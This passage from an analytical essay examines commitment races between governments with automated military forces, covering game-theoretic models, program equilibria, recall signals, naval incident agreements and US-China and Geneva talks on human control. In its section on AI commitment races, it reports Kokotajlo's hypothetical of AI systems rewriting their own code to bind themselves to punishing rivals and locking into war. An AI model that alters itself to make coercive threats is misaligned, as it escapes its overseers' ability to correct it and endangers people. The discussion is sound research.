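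The advantage of binding first may still cause a race to build automated commitment systems. While only one government has such a system, it can bind itself without any risk that its rival will do the same. The rival therefore has a strong reason to build its own quickly, even if it would prefer that neither side had one. Once it does, both governments can bind themselves at short notice.

### Commitment races between AI systems

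The phrase "commitment race" comes from a debate about future AI systems. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose every action purely by its expected consequences. Such agents are "bullies", who threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in, and "cowards", who give in to any credible threat. The agent that commits first can therefore dictate to one that commits later, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

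Binding first here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, even if the other agent committed earlier. An agent that learns its rival has already thrown out the steering wheel will swerve, so it would have done better to commit before finding out. Kokotajlo compares this to a game in which the players would all gain by learning more before they act, but each gains individually by acting sooner. They may therefore commit while they still understand little.

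In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about this problem, and each then alters itself to punish anyone who bullies it. Neither sets out to exploit anyone, but they have adopted slightly different definitions of a fair share. When they meet years later, each mistakes the other's reasonable request for bullying, and they are locked into war.

Kokotajlo responds to the objection that brutal threats are rare among people by arguing that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system could do so by changing its code. One example is a friend of Kokotajlo's who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily couldn't commit herself to it. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big.

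A government is a poor match for these agents because it has allies, voters and a reputation to consider, and it can't rewrite its own character. Its automated forces are a closer match because their rules are code. A government could also act on the same incentive to remain ignorant, for example by ordering its commanders to activate the boats without waiting for reports on what the other side has activated. That order would be foolish in the model with an hour's delay, but it follows from the wish to avoid learning that the other side has activated first and having to yield.

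One response is to become "updateless", which means choosing the policy that looks best before knowing anything about the rival and following it whatever one learns later. In chicken, an updateless agent could hold 10% of the time even against a rival that has visibly bound itself. Even this small chance of refusal would make binding unprofitable for the rival, whose average payoff would be 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, compared with 0 from settling.

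But this policy is also a commitment. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once, and expects agents to have strong reasons to do it early. The policy deters only a rival that knows about it before binding itself. Against a rival that is already bound, it has no benefit and lowers the updateless side's average from −1 to −1.9. If both sides adopt such policies but disagree about who is the bully, each will sometimes refuse what the other considers a fair demand.

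*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that there is no time pressure, because an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at the other's commitment. Both sides can then choose carefully and aim for a nearly even split.

The post also proposes punishments that grow with the size of the disagreement. Suppose two sides divide a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small overlap destroys 6% of the pie instead of all of it. Under the same rule, two sides that each demanded 60% would end up with 20% each.

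Within days, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent might add an exception and yield to a rival that had made itself unable to back down, provided the rival had done so without knowing about the exception. If agents make such exceptions, becoming unable to back down is an advantage after all, and the race may start again, even though each exception seems harmless because it can't have encouraged that rival. The author still thought that graded punishment might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

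Of the post's claims, the one about time pressure applies least well to military crises. The only deadline for the AI systems in the post is the moment they look at each other, whereas two navies face a further deadline because the frigate keeps sailing. Graded punishment also requires damage that can be inflicted in small amounts, and two missiles fired at a ship do too much damage at once.

### Speed, numbers and binding

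People who talk about an "AI arms race" usually don't mean a race to bind. Scharre argues that military competition in AI was not an arms race in the usual sense. Scholars apply that term to rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast, typically by more than 10% a year against a normal 4% to 5%. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget, though that figure is now six years old. Scharre's other objection, which is less dated, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

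Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Each side might automate more only to keep up with the other's speed, and end with no lead and less control.

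| What a side races for | What it gains | Must the rival know? | Does a working recall signal spoil the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| binding first | the rival gives way | yes | yes |
| speed | its forces react sooner in a fight | no | no |
| numbers | it can afford to lose more machines | no | no |

A government that wants to bind itself must reveal its plans and give up its ability to recall its weapons, while one that wants only speed or numbers can keep its plans secret and its recall signal working. The two contests are therefore easy to tell apart in principle, but a race for speed can also leave a government unable to stop. If a navy speeds up its boats until a fight lasts ten minutes, and its recall signal takes thirty, it can no longer call them back in time, even though it never meant to give up that choice.

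Haste can also lead a military to commit itself by mistake. Scharre warns of a race to the bottom on safety, in which militaries shorten their tests to field a system sooner. Schedule pressure can cut testing even without a rival close behind, as it did with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow. That airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. A navy that skipped tests of its recall signal could find out in a crisis that the signal did not work.

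### The reasons American officials give

Officials' recent statements help show which of these contests the United States thinks it is in. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) report that people still argue over the word "race" but generally agree that the competition in AI is urgent. In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for less red tape and more money for drones, which he described as the "biggest battlefield innovation in a generation", according to JBER's *Accelerating the fight for drone dominance*. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, opened its January 2026 AI strategy with the aim of American dominance and expected AI to redefine military affairs within a decade. The strategy's first seven projects, including Swarm Forge and Agent Network, have "aggressive timelines", according to AFCEA, an association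 for military communications specialists.

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum that puts one manager in charge of the department's uncrewed systems, makes the most explicit comparison with rivals. It states that adversaries together produce millions of such systems every year and that the United States has been slow to field them at scale.

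On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would spread autonomous and robotic systems through the armed forces. He promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'*). Congress still has to approve the command.

Vincent (2026) obtained the 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, which sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The memo gives the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and at scale, providing lasting combat power and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy weapons that cost more than one's own. The team behind the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle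 in which English longbows beat a larger, armoured French army. Hegseth drew the comparison to argue that cheap drones can defeat expensive older weapons.

These are reasons to race for numbers, low cost and speed of adoption, but not to give up control in order to make a rival back down. Longbows can win battles whether or not the enemy has heard of them, and archers can stop shooting when ordered to.

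The absence of any mention of binding is some evidence against the race argument, since a government that wanted to bind itself would have a motive to say so. The evidence is limited because officials write such memos for commanders, companies and Congress, and cost and speed are the arguments most likely to win funding. A government could also wait for a crisis before announcing that its boats would no longer take orders. These statements also give only American reasons, and Chinese or Russian planners may have others.

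The statements also don't show that automation for other reasons is harmless. A navy that buys thousands of uncrewed boats because they are cheap has most of what it needs to bind itself later. It would then only have to change its orders and software, which would take far less time than building the boats and which a rival could not see by satellite.

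## Arrangements that keep commitments from colliding

Two commitments collide when both are in force, neither side can withdraw its own, each side committed itself without knowing of the other's commitment, and the forces cannot carry out both without fighting. An arrangement that removes any one of these conditions prevents the collision. Most such arrangements also make threats less believable, so a government that hopes to make its rival back down has a reason to refuse them.

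### Automating the signal instead of the fight

A government can give up control over how it shows its resolve and still keep control over whether it fights. Hiroto Sawada, Raphael Boleslavsky, Kristopher Ramsay and Mehdi Shadmehr propose this in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*. In their model, a defender holds something a challenger wants, and only the defender learns whether it values that thing enough to fight for it. The defender takes some visible action, the challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then fights or gives way.

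The defender could sink costs by spending money on exercises or troop movements, or it could tie its hands with a public promise. Sawada and colleagues add another option, in which the defender publishes a binding rule before it learns how much it will care. The rule fixes which costly action the defender will take in each case, but the defender remains free to fight or back down.

One of their examples has a prize worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. The defender would win a war 60% of the time and lose 1.5 by fighting, whether or not it won. War is therefore worth 0.3 to a resolved defender and −1.02 to an unresolved one, while giving way is worth 0 to both. A third of challengers want the prize so much that they attack even when certain to meet resistance. Suppose also that the defender is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved.

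Without a rule, an unresolved defender could gain 0.53 by passing for a resolved one, because doing so would keep two-thirds of challengers away from a prize worth 0.8 to it. A resolved defender therefore has to spend 0.53 on exercises to be believed. If a rule prevents this imitation, the resolved defender only has to do something visibly different, and the cheapest available action, which costs 0.1 in the example, is enough. The table applies their formulas to these numbers.

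| How the defender signals | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Costly actions, chosen once it knows its resolve | 0.78 | 17% |
| Costly actions, fixed in advance by a rule | 1.00 | 17% |
| Public promise, with a penalty of at most 0.6 for retreat | 0.73 | 29% |
| Public promise, with a penalty above 1.02 for retreat | 1.15 | 33% |

A penalty of 0.6 is too small to stop bluffing. An unresolved defender makes the promise 22% of the time and backs down if anyone attacks. Challengers know that some promises are bluffs, so 57% of them attack a defender who has made one, and some of them meet a defender who fights. A penalty above 1.02 makes even an unresolved defender prefer war to retreat. That gives the defender its best average result, but the challengers who attack regardless always meet resistance, and war is twice as likely as under the rule.

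The rule therefore works better than tying one's hands when leaders can't create a large penalty for retreat. Sawada and colleagues prove that this holds however likely the defender is to be resolved, and they cite research suggesting that such penalties are rare. When leaders can't create one, the rule also makes war less likely than a public promise would. Compared with ordinary costly signals, the rule saves money but doesn't change the chance of war.

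If the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, the rule with the lowest average loss has the unresolved defender take the action that would usually signal resolve, while the resolved defender does nothing. With an 80% chance of resolve and an action that imposes a loss of 0.1, the average loss falls from 0.08 to 0.02. It would be hard to hold an unresolved government to this rule, because its own system would reveal that the government was about to give way, and ministers would want to switch the system off. Sawada and colleagues leave the case of a government that can tamper with its rule to future research.

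They see parts of such a system in existing alert levels. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the Soviet Union would notice at once if American forces lowered their state of readiness, and that keeping it high was using up large amounts of spare parts. An automated version could issue warnings or fire ammunition where it would hurt nobody. But the program would first need a measure of how much the government cared, and a government that wanted to bluff could enter a false one.

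A government that automates only its signals can't cause a locked-in collision by doing so, because every shot still needs a decision, but it loses the ability to bluff. In the example, challengers always attack a defender that has shown itself to be unresolved, and the defender always gives way.

Only the defender signals in this model. If both sides followed such rules, the signals would settle a crisis between a resolved state and an unresolved one. Two unresolved states would learn that each would rather yield than fight, but they would still be in an ordinary game of chicken, with no way to determine which one yields. Two resolved states would learn that neither will give way, and they would still have to find a compromise. The signals could also cause alarm, as Russia's preparations did in July 1914, because a costly military exercise may look like the start of an attack.

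### Leaving a way back

A government that automates its response can keep a signal to recall it. A rival that knows about the signal has more reason to press on, but how much more depends on how likely a recall is.

Let r be the probability that the signal works and the government uses it. A rival gets −1 if it gives way. If it sails on, it gets +1 with probability r and −C otherwise, so it should sail on only if r is above (C − 1)/(C + 1).

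| Crash cost (C) | The rival should test the boats if r is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 98% |

With C at 10, a recall that works 80% of the time would stop four out of five unwanted attacks and still leave the rival deterred. The worse the fight would be, the more reliable the recall can be without tempting the rival to test the commitment. If two governments have both bound themselves by mistake, and each has an independent 80% chance of calling its boats off, they collide 4% of the time if both try and 20% if only one does. Each would still rather have the other try, so they are back in a game of chicken, though a less dangerous one.

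This result depends on the rival's estimate of r. If the rival believes the recall works 95% of the time when it actually works 80% of the time, it will sail on, and one test in five will end in a fight. A navy may not know how reliable its own recall is either, especially if the other side can jam the link. Jamming a recall signal during a crisis is usually a mistake, since it takes away the other side's ability to yield. Two governments could promise not to interfere with each other's recall links without losing leverage in the crisis, although a navy that expected a long war might still want to jam them.

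Delay is another safeguard. The government with the picket needs half an hour to learn of a frigate, decide and get a signal through. If the boats waited half an hour after the frigate crossed the line, it would be ten nautical miles past the line, almost a fifth of the way across a strait 100 km wide. It would be better for the boats to raise the alarm when the frigate is still ten nautical miles short of the line. The firing rule stays the same, so the threat loses credibility only because the government has time to change its mind.

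A delay can also apply to the commitment itself. Suppose two governments agree that an automated response takes effect only 24 hours after it is announced, and that either government can withdraw its own before then. Schelling's crossing letters would then do no harm, because each side would receive the other's before its own became final. The governments also need a rule for conflicting announcements. If the earlier one stands, they may still race to announce first, but the slower side will know it was second. If conflicting announcements cancel each other, either side can block the other's commitment by making its own, so committing first brings no advantage.

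The waiting period makes the commitment less credible because the rival has 24 hours to cross the line before the boats are bound. A government might also cheat by switching on its system without announcing it. A government that wants leverage has a reason to announce, since a secret commitment would give it none, but a government that automates for speed lacks that reason.

Finally, a commitment can expire. In the bargaining models, commitments that end in time cause delay instead of a lasting loss. If the submersibles in Leys's imagined war had disarmed themselves after seven days, the Chinese cruiser would have survived the ceasefire talks.

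A rival that knows when a commitment expires can wait it out. A navy that wants to send one frigate through the strait to make a point loses little by sailing on Saturday if the boats go inert on Friday night. An invasion fleet that depends on tides and surprise may lose its chance by waiting. An expiry date therefore weakens a threat much more when the action it is meant to deter can be delayed. It also helps the government that made the threat, which can let the commitment lapse instead of ordering a retreat in public.

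### Commitments that depend on each other

A government would not need to keep a way to reverse its commitments if its forces could tell what the other side's forces were programmed to do. Game theorists have studied this possibility through games in which players submit computer programs that read each other's code and then choose an action. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea program equilibrium in 2004. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee and Howard had shown the main effect in the 1980s.

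In chicken with C at 10, each government could program its boats to yield if the other side's program is identical and to hold otherwise. If both use this program, both sides' boats yield and each government gets 0. If A uses any other program, B's boats hold and A gets at best −1. Neither government gains by changing its program alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, unlike in ordinary chicken.

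Tennenholtz proved a general version of this result, called a folk theorem. Programs can support any average result that gives each side at least what it could secure against a rival determined to hurt it. In chicken that minimum is −1, because a side can always yield. The theorem also allows equilibria in which the sides sometimes crash. For example, if two programs recognise each other and then each hold 32% of the time, they would crash in 10% of meetings and each side would average −1.

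The old equilibria also remain when programs can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates the theorem that each equilibrium in which the players don't choose at random remains an equilibrium if every player submits a program that always takes that player's equilibrium action. For example, A could load "always hold" and B "always yield". Each government also chooses its program without knowing what the other will load. If A loads "always hold" while B loads the program that yields only to its own copy, the boats crash.

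Commitments that depend on each other can also be impossible to satisfy together, as when A yields only if B yields, and B yields only if A holds. In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet found a set of conditional commitments that avoids this problem. Their commitment folk theorem shows that two players can use these commitments to support the same range of results, although each remains free to play without committing. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Schelling's 1956 essay and describes the 2010 work as replacing computer programs with commitment devices in general. A treaty that takes effect only when both sides ratify it is a simple device of this kind.

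### When the programs fail to recognise each other

Requiring identical programs is brittle because two navies might write the same rule in different words, or one might fix a harmless error and forget to tell the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the setting for most of this research, both sides defect if their programs fail to recognise each other. In chicken, both hold, which is the worst result for each. If recognition fails with probability m, each side's average payoff is −10m, which is worse than in ordinary chicken without any programs once m passes 1%.

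Researchers have designed programs that can cooperate without being exact copies of each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that two FairBots provably cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. Another design simulates the other program and copies its action, except that it cooperates immediately with a small fixed probability. Without that exception, two such programs would simulate each other forever. This design works even when the other program is hard to understand, but it supports fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

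In chicken, a program can also respond less harshly to a stranger, by yielding to its own copy and otherwise holding only 10% of the time. A rival that loads "always hold" instead then averages 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, and a rival that loads "always yield" also averages −0.1. Both do worse than the 0 they would get from the shared program, so this much milder threat is still just enough to make the shared program an equilibrium. If two honest programs fail to recognise each other, they now crash 1% of the time instead of always. A navy would have to let a random number generator decide whether to hold, and admirals may resist that.

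### Making the crash less severe without making it more likely

The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider a case in which each side has already handed its decision to a representative, such as a program, and nobody can be sure which equilibrium the representatives will reach. The two sides may still be able to agree on new instructions that leave neither worse off, and in some cases leave both better off, whatever the representatives would have done under the old ones. They call this a safe Pareto improvement, after the economists' term for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

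Suppose the programs on both sides' boats hold 10% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. The governments agree to replace their missiles with a device that only wrecks engines, so that a crash has a payoff of −2 instead of −10. They instruct the programs to keep choosing as though the payoff were still −10. The boats win, yield and crash as often as before, but the crashes do less damage, so each side's average payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.02.

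The instruction to keep treating the crash as a disaster is essential. If the programs used the new payoff, C would be 2. Each side would hold half the time, a quarter of their meetings would end in a crash, and each side would average −0.5, a loss five times as large as it would be without the gentler weapons.

Each government has a reason to cheat on that instruction. If B's boats hold 10% of the time and a crash has a payoff of only −2, A could order its boats always to hold and get an average payoff of 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. Each government therefore has to check the other's program and go back to missiles if the check fails. Engine-wrecking devices would also deter human captains less. A captain who ranks the outcomes this way would sail on unless the boats were at least 50% likely to hold, compared with 10% before.

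### Why rival militaries rarely show their code

All these schemes require each side to know what the other's forces will do. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a state has good reason not to show an enemy the code that controls its forces. Designs that run the other side's program require even more disclosure, since the enemy would have a working copy on which to rehearse an attack. It could learn, for example, exactly how close it can sail before the boats react.

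Even if a country disclosed all its code, a rival couldn't be sure that the boats were running that code. The country could install different software the day after an inspection. Missile counts are easier to verify because a missile takes longer to build than a program takes to install. Programs that learn from data are also hard to predict from their code, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies* proposes having a language model interpret an opponent's program instead of requiring a proof. The model will sometimes be wrong, and if two boats in a game of chicken respond harshly to programs they don't recognize, even a few mistakes could cause a collision.

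Rivals may not need to share much. In the strait, A and B avoid a fight if each knows where the other's patrol and firing lines are, and each can state those in a sentence. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that much military AI has commercial origins, so its standards and testing practices are already partly public. Governments can refer to these in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. Such standards could show that a navy tests its recall signal properly, but not what its boats will do when a frigate crosses the line.

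### Rules for ships that meet at sea

The best-known precedent for an agreement about dangerous encounters is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the US navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Sergei Gorshkov, signed in Moscow in 1972. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships shadowed, harassed and sometimes hit each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan within two days.

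Under the agreement, ships had to keep well clear of each other and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Aircraft could not simulate attacks either. The two sides were to announce dangerous activities on the high seas three to five days ahead, report collisions through naval attachés, and meet every year to review how the rules were working.

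These rules make the two sides' triggers more compatible, in that a ship can do its job without doing the things most likely to make the other side shoot. They also bind both navies at once, and they take little from a government's ability to threaten, because it can still send its ships wherever it wants. The government gives up only playing chicken with its ships, which some captains had been doing.

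The agreement did not settle disputes about who could sail where. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships, the USS Yorktown and the USS Caron, in the Black Sea. The United States claimed a right to pass peacefully through Soviet coastal waters there, which the Soviet Union denied. Each navy was following an order that was lawful under its own government's reading of the law, and the two orders were incompatible. In 1989 the governments adopted a common interpretation of the right of passage, which dealt with the conflict more directly than rules of conduct could.

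Navies with uncrewed boats could write similar rules into software, but "well clear" would have to become a number. The 1972 agreement set no distance and relied on captains to judge. The software would also have to detect whether a gun is pointed at the boat, and an error could start the fight the rule is meant to prevent.

### American and Chinese statements on human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese government reported agreement that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account mentioned a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", due to meet by November 2026, and a bilateral channel for incidents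 involving it. Lonergan treats these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. She stresses that they are not arms control and have no means of enforcement or verification.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This statement covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is one official's spoken account. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

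If both governments kept to the 2024 statement, neither could hand a nuclear launch to a machine, so two automated nuclear threats could not collide. This would remove the condition of irrevocability on both sides at once, for the weapons where a collision would be worst. Each side would lose the use of automated nuclear threats, a tactic that Schwartz and Horowitz tested on British participants, but their results suggest that the loss would be modest.

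The wording leaves gaps. A leader who switches on an automatic system in advance could claim that doing so was "the decision to use" the weapons. The Soviet Perimeter system, which kept an official in a bunker, would arguably have complied. "Involved" is weaker still, since it could cover an operator with a minute to override a machine. Perry World House finds that governments have fairly easily disavowed the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons, but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Neither understanding stops two leaders from making public threats that they can't both honour.

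### The talks in Geneva

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but they did not promise that it would be binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

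Drafters of such arrangements can build on a report that a group of government experts adopted in September. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the report's definition of these systems, which covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without a human operator stepping in. An uncrewed missile boat that can sink a frigate would meet this definition even while it was shooting only at other uncrewed boats. A drone built only to destroy other drones might not, although two swarms of such drones could start a fight between states.

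Some of the experts' draft clauses would limit how firmly a state could bind itself. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, an earlier draft by the group, would have required limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it can attack on its own. States would also have had to ensure that they could deactivate their weapons in time, or that the weapons would destroy or disable themselves. The picket without a receiver could meet this last requirement with a timer that disables it, which would make its commitment temporary but no easier to withdraw before the timer ran out.

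These clauses are meant to protect people from weapons that their owners can't control, and each state would apply them to its own forces. A and B could both keep their boats within every limit on time and area and still send them to the same strip of water with orders to fire on each other. Some states also read the text narrowly. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text's references to control do not require constant direct human control of a weapon.

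None of these agreements obliges a government to tell its rival when it switches on an automated response. The American and Chinese channel comes closest, but it is meant for incidents that have already happened. A message at activation would shorten the time each side needs to notice the other's commitment. In the earlier calculation of randomly timed commitments, shortening that time sharply lowered the chance of a collision. But a bluffing government would have as much reason to send the message as one that had really committed, and the rival would have to decide whether to believe it in the few minutes the message saved.
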